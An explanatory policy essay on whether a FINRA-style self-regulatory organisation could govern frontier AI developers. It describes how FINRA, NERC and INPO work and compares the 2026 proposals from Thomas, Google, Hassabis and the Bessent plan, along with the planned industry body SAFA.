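# Self-regulatory organisations as a model for frontier AI standards

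## How self-regulation works in American securities markets

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms. The best-known American SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms, the companies that buy and sell shares and bonds for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA. In 2026 Google, the head of its AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, and parts of the US administration proposed a body like FINRA for the developers of the most capable AI models, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning one with no government agency above it. Much of the argument over these plans is about what a body like FINRA can do to a firm, and who can stop it.

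The term "SRO" is used loosely. In its weakest sense, it means a voluntary association that firms can leave when a rule starts to cost them money. The Frontier Model Forum, through which most of the large American AI developers coordinate their work on risk, is an SRO in this sense. It lacks statutory powers, compulsory membership and government oversight. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, treats these three features as what separates FINRA from voluntary self-regulation.

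FINRA is a supervised SRO, so its supervisor, the SEC, can approve, change or overturn its rules and penalties. It is also backed by a membership gate, a rule that bars firms from an activity or market unless they belong to the SRO and follow its rules.

A self-regulatory body can have near-universal membership without being supervised. The institute that American nuclear operators set up has no supervisor, and no statute requires operators to join. Every operator belongs anyway, because the other operators and the industry's insurer make staying out very unattractive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that AI companies and lawmakers have rallied behind a "FINRA for AI", but it is unclear which of these arrangements they have in mind.

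### From the 1934 Act to FINRA

Stock exchanges disciplined their own members long before federal regulation began. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress passed after the crash of 1929, created the SEC and required exchanges to register with it, but left them wide discretion to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, described the government's role this way, as quoted by the Cato Institute: "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to dealers who traded directly with one another instead of on an exchange, by letting them form associations and register these with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939.

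NASD membership was legally optional for more than forty years. The Maloney Act encouraged dealers to join by allowing the association to forbid its members to give outside dealers better terms than they gave the general public. A dealer who stayed out therefore lost the trade discounts the business depended on. Some still stayed out, and the SEC regulated them directly from the mid-1960s until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

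The SEC's role grew in the meantime. In 1975 Congress required federal approval or review of more SRO rules and penalties, and gave the SEC more power to change SRO rules and write its own. The Cato Institute calls this trend the federalization of self-regulation and considers it a warning to anyone who wants to copy the model. FINRA was formed in 2007, when NASD merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's member firms. Until then, many large brokers had been regulated by both.

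The shift from self-regulation to direct SEC control continues. FINRA and the national exchanges, 29 SROs in all, jointly own a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, and they and the brokers report trading data to it. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the database and pay its costs with money appropriated by Congress. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC's reason was that having 29 owners had made the system hard to administer.

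### Getting in

A new broker must register with the SEC and apply to FINRA, whose staff review its business plan, capital, managers and how it intends to supervise its employees. Employees who deal with customers must also pass examinations and register. FINRA says a firm must register with it to do securities business with the investing public, though federal law allows a narrow exception for firms that trade only on exchanges of which they are members.

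A company listing its shares can choose among exchanges, and so among sets of rules, but a broker has no alternative to FINRA. As Thomas points out, this puts at least one side of virtually every securities transaction in the country under FINRA's rules, including every trade in corporate bonds. It also makes expulsion a serious penalty, since a firm that loses its membership has for practical purposes lost its business.

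Most of FINRA's member firms are small. Sokobin (2026), in *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, counts 3,184 member firms in 2025, with 639,723 registered representatives (the individual brokers) working for them. FINRA classed 2,832 of these firms as small, meaning they had 150 representatives or fewer, and 155 as large, meaning they had 500 or more. During the year, 163 firms left and 98 joined, and all of the new firms were small.

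### Making a rule

FINRA's staff draft a rule, often after publishing a notice to seek views from members and the public. The board then votes on it. For example, in June 2026 the board approved a proposal to make permanent a pilot that lets firms inspect their own offices remotely. According to FINRA's *Report on June Meeting* (2026), the proposal drew on data from the pilot and on responses to an earlier notice.

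After FINRA's board approves a rule, FINRA must file the proposal with the SEC before it can take effect. The SEC publishes the proposal and runs its own comment period. It must then decide whether the rule is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act, which among other things forbids rules that burden competition unnecessarily. The SEC has 45 days from publication, which it can extend to 90, to approve the proposal, reject it or open formal proceedings. If it opens proceedings, it must decide no later than 240 days after publication, or the rule counts as approved.

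One ordinary case illustrates the pace of rule changes. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) concerns two FINRA rules, on underwriting terms and on private placements (sales of securities outside the public markets). FINRA filed the change on 22 January 2026, and the SEC issued its notice five days later and a further release on the same file on 23 April (SEC, 2026).

If comments expose a problem at this stage, FINRA normally rewrites the text itself. On 30 June 2026, FINRA (2026) answered comments on a proposal about performance projections in firms' communications with the public, and filed a partial amendment the same day. The SEC then took another round of comments on the amended version. The SEC can also change an SRO's rules without the SRO's consent, but it must conduct its own rulemaking to do so.

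Minor changes are faster: a new fee or an interpretation of an existing rule can take effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it. Thomas thinks this fast track is much of the model's appeal for AI, where a test can go out of date within months. But the fast track is only for minor changes, so a new duty that firms dislike would go through the slower process.

### Who runs it and who pays

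FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes the organisation as a private, not-for-profit membership body that is responsible under federal law for supervising its members but is not part of the government. Of its 22 board seats, 10 are reserved for people from member firms, 11 for public members and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the 10 industry governors, voting by size class so that the largest firms cannot take every seat. Small firms elect three, mid-size firms one and large firms three. The board appoints the remaining governors from candidates proposed by its own nominating committee. The board can grow to 25, and FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) assigns any extra seats to public members.

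A public governor must have no current material business relationship with a broker or an SRO, but may have had one in the past. The eleven current public governors hold half the seats and outnumber industry governors by one. They include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading. The chair is an industry governor, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial.

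The public majority on FINRA's board goes back to an SEC enforcement action against NASD in 1996, and on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC for permission to reverse it. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), the new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. FINRA mainly argues that NASD's sale of the Nasdaq stock market in 2006 removed the conflicts of interest behind the 1996 order. FINRA needs approval for the change because the SEC supervises it, and the SEC had not ruled on the request when the report appeared in late November.

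The industry pays for all of this. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1,224.1 million, about 10 per cent below the 2025 budget, and operating revenues of $1,623.4 million. Some two thirds of the revenue, $1,089.2 million, comes from regulatory fees that rise with a firm's income, its trading and its number of brokers. Those fees equal about 0.14 per cent of the $776.8 billion that member firms took in during 2025. FINRA leaves fines out of its budget planning, accounts for them separately and does not allow them to influence pay, so that staff have no incentive to seek them. Its funding does not need an annual vote of Congress, and Thomas, using a slightly higher figure of $1.3 billion, observes that its budget is almost as large as the SEC's.

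### One broker, from examination to appeal

Suppose Harrow Lane Securities, a fictional firm with forty brokers, sells its customers stakes in a private oil venture. FINRA's rules require the firm to file the offering documents for such a sale, but it doesn't file any. The partner responsible for checking the sales has been earning commission on them.

FINRA's staff examine every member firm, some each year and others less often, depending on how risky the firm looks. At Harrow Lane, the examiners ask for the sales records and find the gap. Many firms in this position get a letter listing the problems, fix them and face no further action. Harrow Lane's lapse looks deliberate, so the examiners pass the file to FINRA's enforcement staff. A large share of cases start from examinations or routine surveillance of trading, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Forward Report May Reshape Enforcement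 Expectations for Member Firms*.

FINRA's enforcement staff demand documents and testimony under Rule 8210. As a private body, FINRA has no subpoena power, but it hardly needs it, because a broker who refuses to answer can lose the right to work in the industry. Its power to investigate therefore depends, like its power to punish, on its control over who may work in the industry.

Next comes a Wells notice, a letter in which the staff tell the firm that they intend to recommend charges and invite it to respond. Harrow Lane may still have to answer questions after that, because the SEC held in an opinion of 28 May 2026 that FINRA can continue to compel testimony after sending the notice (discussed in Soto and Bustillo, 2026, *How Wells Notice Ruling Signals Future Of SEC Enforcement*).

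Most firms settle at around this point by signing a letter in which they accept FINRA's findings and a penalty, and give up their right to appeal. Whether the two sides negotiate on equal terms is contentious. In June 2026 FINRA published an outside review of its enforcement work, by a law professor and a former SEC commissioner. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Enforcement* (2026) lists the main recommendations: staff should tell a firm in writing as soon as its case reaches enforcement, explain their theory of the case in more detail before any settlement, and let firms take disputes over excessive document requests to a neutral arbiter. The review does not itself change any rules, but FINRA's leaders have said they will act on it.

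Harrow Lane won't settle, so FINRA files a complaint. The panel that hears it consists of a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. It fines Harrow Lane $150,000, orders it to repay customers and bans it from selling private placements for six months. By comparison, FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's total fines at $74.2 million across the whole membership, and FINRA recently announced a $20 million penalty against UBS Financial Services for weak controls on money laundering.

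The first appeal goes to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee whose members come partly from the industry and partly from outside it. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2025) names a Rutgers Law School professor among the new appointments from outside. Harrow Lane has 25 days to file. The appeal suspends the penalties, but the council can raise them as well as lower them.

If the council upholds the decision, the firm has 30 days to apply to the SEC, which reviews the record afresh. The SEC may cancel or reduce the penalty but not increase it. Harrow Lane can then go to a federal court of appeals, which mainly considers whether the SEC applied the law correctly and had substantial evidence for its findings. A contested case can easily take years from the first examination to a court's ruling.

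FINRA's fines and suspensions are put on hold while the SEC considers the case, but expulsions ordinarily are not, so an expelled firm could go out of business before any public official has looked at the merits. A federal appeals court has found that FINRA likely cannot use its expedited procedure to expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the case. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a broker whom FINRA had penalised asked the Supreme Court to review FINRA's power to impose fines in-house.

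### The electric grid and the nuclear plants

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC and certified it in 2006 under a law Congress passed in 2005. Teams from the industry draft a standard, industry voters ballot on it, and a board of trustees with no ties to the industry adopts it and files it with FERC. FERC can approve the standard or send it back, and it can order NERC to write one on a given subject, but it doesn't draft standards itself. Six regional bodies do most of the inspecting and propose most of the penalties, under powers delegated by NERC. Owners, operators and users of the bulk power system don't have to join NERC, because the statute binds them all regardless of membership.

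The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is an example of self-regulation without government supervision. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, and every operator of a commercial reactor in the country belongs. Teams of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other operators visit each plant about every two years, grade it, and report in confidence to the company's chief executive. INPO can't fine an operator or close a plant. Its leverage comes from the other chief executives, who learn one another's grades, and from the industry's mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when setting premiums. A federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, independently licenses and inspects the same plants, but it doesn't approve INPO's standards or hear appeals from its judgements.

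### Terms for AI

Anyone building a similar system for AI has to decide who must join. The usual answer is frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but people disagree about which companies qualify. Thomas would decide by computing power, revenue and research spending, and expects perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's three thousand.

Lawmakers have leaned on computing power, because they can put a number on it. The unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and training compute is the total count of such operations that went into making a model. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures a chip's speed.) A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, times the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training text.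 A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would come to

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The model in the example would be subject to the extra duties in the European law but not to those in the Californian one.

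A model's weights are the fixed values its parameters have after training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer may carry out a pre-release evaluation, which tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Outsiders can also run these tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does this work for the US government.

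The developer can then keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further for their own purposes. This is called retraining or fine-tuning, and it takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch.

Two more parties stand between a model and the people it affects. A host, such as a cloud provider, runs models on its computers for others. A deployer uses a model in a product or service, such as a bank's automated help desk. OpenAI is the developer, host and deployer when it serves its own models through ChatGPT. With an open-weight model, the developer, the person who retrained it, the host and the deployer may have no connection to each other and be in four different countries.

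## The case for a federally supervised body of AI developers

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a supervised SRO for AI developers in April 2026. The idea resurfaced in June in Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to his article and calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, set out his own version on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist in August, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog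 to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

The idea advanced quickly partly because the companies disliked the alternative the government had just shown them. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

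### Four problems and a proposed answer

Thomas wants the body to deal only with catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems acting on their own in dangerous ways. It would not cover job losses or copyright. He bases his case on four problems that he thinks any regulator of these risks has to solve.

One argument for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. A company that spends longer on testing releases its model later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model. Thomas's main example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less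 time on pre-release testing. Every frontier developer would have to join the SRO and meet the same standard, so none would lose ground by being careful. The statute would also shield members from antitrust law, which makes it risky for rivals to agree on how long to test.

This is the strongest part of the argument, but it depends on compulsory membership, because a common standard doesn't restrain competitors who aren't bound by it. Thomas also accepts without question Anthropic's explanation that competition left it no choice, although a company that breaks a promise has an interest in blaming its rivals.

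Regulators also know much less than the companies. The information they would need about training data, training methods and safety tests is either a trade secret or unwritten know-how, and the government has trouble hiring people who could interpret it. Thomas proposes that the companies lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules. Industry fees would let the SRO pay its own staff market wages.

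Thomas also argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to keep up. A rule written for GPT-3, he says, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. In April he proposed copying FINRA's two tracks. Major rules would have a statutory deadline measured in months, and changes such as a new test benchmark would go through the fast track.

By July, Thomas had changed his account of the law in a way that threatens the speed promised for a supervised body of developers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) holds that the supervisor must approve all new rules before they take effect, because the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule, bars private bodies from wielding government power without government control. The paper doesn't discuss whether a revised benchmark counts as a new rule. If a revision does count, the body would lose much of that speed, since even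 FINRA's ordinary rule changes can spend most of a year at the SEC.

The last of the four problems is that some harms cannot be compensated. A company that caused a catastrophe would be bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. Insurance doesn't cover the rest. Thomas points out that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the $750 million to $2 billion of cover on a single commercial aircraft, and that the government has to provide a further tier. He concludes that someone must check models before release and be able to stop dangerous ones.

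That conclusion supports an ordinary government agency just as well. Thomas accepts in his July article that Congress could in theory give an agency everything he likes about an SRO: high salaries, industry funding, faster rulemaking and industry experts on its committees. He replies that Congress has never done this for a direct regulator but has repeatedly done it for SROs. He is right about the full combination, though Congress has given direct regulators parts of it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself through assessments on those banks and sets its own pay scale. However, it pays no one $1 million a year, which is about what Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs.

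In July, Thomas added an argument about presidential power. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency will follow the party in power. The president can't remove the board of a private non-profit body. Thomas would give its members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board itself dismiss them. His argument reverses the usual worry about private regulators, since it treats the private body as independent and the government agency as the risk.

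The political case is simpler. Companies want a federal law that overrides state AI rules, but they need the support of people worried about safety, who can't get the enforceable rules they want if industry blocks every bill. Thomas thinks an SRO offers enough to both. In the Washington Examiner op-ed *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy makes a case aimed at conservatives, based on the principle "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". In his version, the private body could test models, investigate failures and recommend action, while a federal supervisor would make the final decision on whether a company may release a model.

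### A model that fails a biological-risk test

In Thomas's one worked example, a developer builds a model that scores above a set threshold on the SRO's benchmark for biological risk. In his April article, the SRO is the Frontier Model Forum, which a new federal agency would recognise and supervise. Every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the Forum at the time.

After the high score, the developer must run further safety tests that the Forum has specified in advance and submit the results before deploying the model, though the score itself does not break any rule. If the results are inadequate, the Forum blocks the release unless the developer adds safeguards.

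If the developer releases the model without finishing this process, the Forum can suspend the model and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the Forum does nothing, perhaps because its members would rather not set a precedent, the supervisor could sue to have the model suspended, provided Congress has given it the power to enforce the rules alongside the Forum.

The same case would run differently under Thomas's July design. The SRO's own enforcement staff would do the testing, and a model would have to pass even if the developer meant to use it only internally. A developer that disputed a finding would enter a settlement process aimed at fixing the problem. Formal hearings would be rare, with appeals to the SRO's board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. Thomas expects the SRO to impose mostly lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and the supervisor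 to handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use. This moves the job of pulling a dangerous model off the market mainly to the government, whereas his April design gave it to the industry body.

The other proposals would require much less of the developer, at least at first. Under Google's proposal, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Under Hassabis's plan, it could choose to share the model before release with the new body, which would test it. Nothing in the voluntary stage he describes would stop the developer from releasing the model after a bad result.

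### The designs compared

| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, per Claims Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A new agency built from part of CAISI, inside the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, agency not named | SEC |
| Board | Elected industry members, outnumbered by independents | Industry and independent members, proportions not given | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
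| Who drafts rules | The body's technical staff, helped by staff on loan from members | The body, working with federal experts | The body, consulting developers at first | AI and Wall Street firms would both have a larger role |
| Can the supervisor demand a rule? | Yes, by a deadline, and it can write its own if the response is inadequate | Not specified, though it has a veto | Not specified | Not reported |
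| Staff pay | Roughly $1 million a year for strong engineers | Market rates | Enough to attract top technical talent | Not reported |
| Funding | Levy on providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Check before release | Tests the model must pass | Developer's attestation, alongside annual audits | Review up to 30 days before release | Safety vetting, tests not reported |
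| Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory by statute, possibly after a voluntary start | Audits of procedure first, required audits of models possible later | Voluntary, then required for the US market | Not reported |

The blanks in the last column make it hard to count the plan Bloomberg reported as support for any particular design. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was still under discussion and President Trump had not yet seen it. They could not say what tests it would involve, who would pay or what the SEC would do.

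### Choosing a supervisor

The SEC has more experience of overseeing SROs than any other agency. FERC also supervises an SRO, for the electric grid, under a separate statute, so Kahn (2026) is wrong to describe the SEC in *A FINRA for AI?* as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such bodies. Thomas rejects the SEC as a supervisor because it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

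In April he wanted Congress to create a new agency, as it had created the SEC, and to leave CAISI with its existing work. He would now split CAISI instead, because he thinks a new independent agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. The CAISI staff who evaluate models before release and coordinate between agencies would become the supervisor. They would remain in the Commerce Department but be separate from CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards and doesn't regulate. The rest of CAISI would stay at NIST.

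CAISI, the agency Thomas would build on, is unstable at the moment. Kahn reported in July that its director had resigned after about three months, and that observers believed the centre had lost influence in fights within the administration over who should lead on AI. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. This fits Thomas's view that any supervisor will be under political control, but it also suggests that CAISI may not have the standing to overrule a dozen very powerful companies.

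Google says any number of agencies could fill the role. It holds more firmly that the FARO should not displace existing programmes that give national security agencies early access to certain models with advanced cyber capabilities.

### Seats on the board

Thomas changed his mind most clearly about the board. In April he proposed giving each member company a seat and adding independent directors approved by the supervisor. By July he had decided that this would make the board too large to work and make it easier for a single company to push rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. He would now have the member companies elect a smaller number of industry governors, with two or three more independent governors than industry ones. He would still accept one seat per founding company during a transitional period if that were politically necessary.

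An independent candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors to join the board. The supervisor could veto the result. Thomas wants governors whom the companies respect, and this procedure should produce them. It also lets the companies reject anyone they expect to be troublesome.

Thomas cites FINRA's public majority as a precedent, but FINRA is trying to give it up. Bureaucracy Times reports that FINRA's November proposal would also let industry governors form a majority on the nominating committee, which Thomas would put under independent control. FINRA would keep a public majority on its audit committee.

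Hassabis told Axios that he too wants a mostly independent board, with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Thomas sees no need for prizewinners, because the board would approve rules and settle disputes while staff did the technical work. He would look for members with good judgement and a readiness to challenge the companies, who he thinks would be more like activist investors than eminent academics. He also disagrees with Hassabis on open models. In his plan, companies deploying them would follow the supervisor's rules, under a registry of approved models, and would have no part in running the SRO.

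### Getting the body to write rules

An industry body has little reason to keep adding rules for its own members. Thomas expects that, left alone, it would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The remedy is a credible threat that the supervisor will write the next rule if the body doesn't.

Neither of the two main American precedents quite provides this. FERC can order a standard but, as Thomas reads the law, can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can change an SRO's rules itself. Thomas would combine the two powers, letting the supervisor request a rule on a named subject by a statutory deadline and impose its own if the SRO failed to respond properly.

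A supervisor with that much power could also take over all the rule-writing, which would defeat the purpose of having an SRO. Thomas would therefore confine the supervisor to subjects listed in the statute, require it to take public comment on its requests and give reasons for its rules, and let the courts settle disputes. None of the other proposals addresses this problem. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, raised a version of it with Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Frazier said the SEC has tightened its hold on FINRA over the years and asked whether an AI body might also turn into a slow government agency. Walker agreed it was a good question and said designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives, but he didn't propose any particular safeguard.

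Walker and Thomas disagree more deeply about what the rules should cover. Walker wants to regulate "outputs, not inputs", leaving developers free to reach an agreed level of safety in their own way. Thomas wants examiners to audit how a developer selects data, trains the model and monitors it after release. Google's proposed audits would be much lighter. Outside auditors would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, using predefined sets of documents such as the model cards developers publish to summarise what a model can do and how they tested it. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Such an auditor could catch a company that had skipped a step it promised to take, but would find it harder to catch one whose framework was too weak to begin with, at least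 until the FARO had its own standards to audit against.

### Staff and money

Everyone who addresses pay agrees that the body must compete with the companies for staff. At Thomas's benchmark of roughly $1 million a year per engineer, 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year, before the body bought any computing power for its tests. Split among a dozen members, that is nearly $17 million each, which is small compared with the billions that Thomas says the computing for a frontier model costs.

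Thomas also wants to build up the safety staff inside the companies. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a standing cross-company committee with direct access to the SRO's board. The SRO could license the officers who sign off on its evaluations, which would make them personally accountable. An officer who fell out with an employer would keep the licence and could take it to another company.

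The April proposal would have funded the body through fees on developers. Thomas now prefers a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would then also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American machines, and no single developer would have as much leverage over the budget. Some of the body's money would still come from its members, because some of the largest providers, including Google, also develop frontier models. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a share of spending on computing.

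### From voluntary to compulsory

Hassabis proposes voluntary testing at first and hopes it will become mandatory, although his essay is often described as a proposal for mandatory testing. Developers would initially choose whether to share a model, "up to 30 days before release". Kahn reported this as at least 30 days, but "up to" sets a maximum, so a developer that shared its model three days before launch would comply. Thomas, by contrast, suggested in April that an SRO could set minimum testing periods.

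Hassabis writes that once the tests had proved effective, formalisation "could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He doesn't explain who would judge that the tests were good enough, or mention that Congress would probably have to act. In other ways he is more ambitious than Thomas. He would update the tests about once a quarter at first. In time, the body would write its own tests, which developers could not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough. Axios reported that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

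It is unclear how much Google would make compulsory. The white paper models the FARO on bodies that write and enforce binding rules under a government veto. But the 25 June announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as "voluntary". Google's list of precedents also includes both FINRA, which brokers cannot avoid, and the American Medical Association, which doctors don't have to join to practise.

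Thomas states most explicitly that only a statute can make membership compulsory and the SRO's rules binding. He suggests that, until Congress passes one, the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Once CAISI had approved the group's standards, the government could limit its AI purchases to companies that met them. Hoefer also accepts a voluntary start, noting in the Washington Examiner that brokers went decades without a general duty to join an SRO. He proposes that any compulsory scheme for AI expire after five years unless Congress renews it.

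### Who endorsed what

Hassabis's proposal received a lot of praise from his competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Kahn also names Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box as supporters. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, adds the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya.

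The heads of the companies that would have to submit models were more careful. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Hassabis told Axios only that the heads of the other major labs agreed "at a high level". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants binding regulation, but by a federal agency instead, one that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

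David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, thought such a body had merit and would be better than direct government regulation. In the same week, Claims Journal reports, he complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models, so he probably would not support the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety research organisation LawZero, wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory system and independent audits of whether companies met the standards, though he understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary one.

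The July agreement covered an industry-funded body of experts to which companies would at first submit their models voluntarily. It did not cover a supervisor that could write rules over the industry's objections or a law that could keep a model off the market, and Thomas's answer to the race between companies depends on both.

Bessent has since sounded warier of the large developers. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he testified to a House committee in September, warning against letting "these large labs have regulatory capture" and calling for more open models. The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation on AI, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and in September it brought the large companies together to sign a voluntary accord with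 no formal means of enforcement.

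## The case for an industry body without a government supervisor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight for their standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), but decided to go ahead without it. The main argument for doing so is that they could have working standards within months, while Congress is still deciding whether to act. Lawmakers could make those standards compulsory later.

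### The order that stalled

In June President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. Officials finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline, but according to Semafor's *White House Silent on Public Release of Its AI Framework*, the White House would not say whether it planned to publish it.

Another order, which would have gone further, never got past a draft. The White House had considered an AI regulator run jointly by government and industry, according to 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. 李 blames the failure on public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes instead that the draft did not win enough support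 inside the administration. Both summarise the same report by the technology news site The Information, and both explanations could be right. Huang did have the president's attention, as Trump telephoned him while Huang was on stage at a conference in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If so, SAFA is partly the administration's idea, though there is no sign that officials promised a law or a supervisor in return. Thomas argues that only a statute can make membership compulsory, so the companies may have lost less than it seems when the order stalled.

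The most obvious candidate for a supervisor, the government's testing unit CAISI (which the administration has renamed CAISSI), is also weak. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the unit has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At Thomas's figure of $1 million for a strong engineer, that would pay for ten engineers, with nothing left for computers.

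Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the unit's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration could soften the unit's findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer ties will bring it more money. The critics' concern gives SAFA's founders a second argument, besides speed, because a supervisor under political pressure might not make an industry body more trustworthy. But the same concern supports having a better supervisor at least as much as it supports having none.

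### SAFA as reported

OpenAI has confirmed only the outline. On 15 September it said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea came from Hassabis's July proposal. A spokesperson also told CNBC that the companies were actively discussing a joint safety framework, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026) in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

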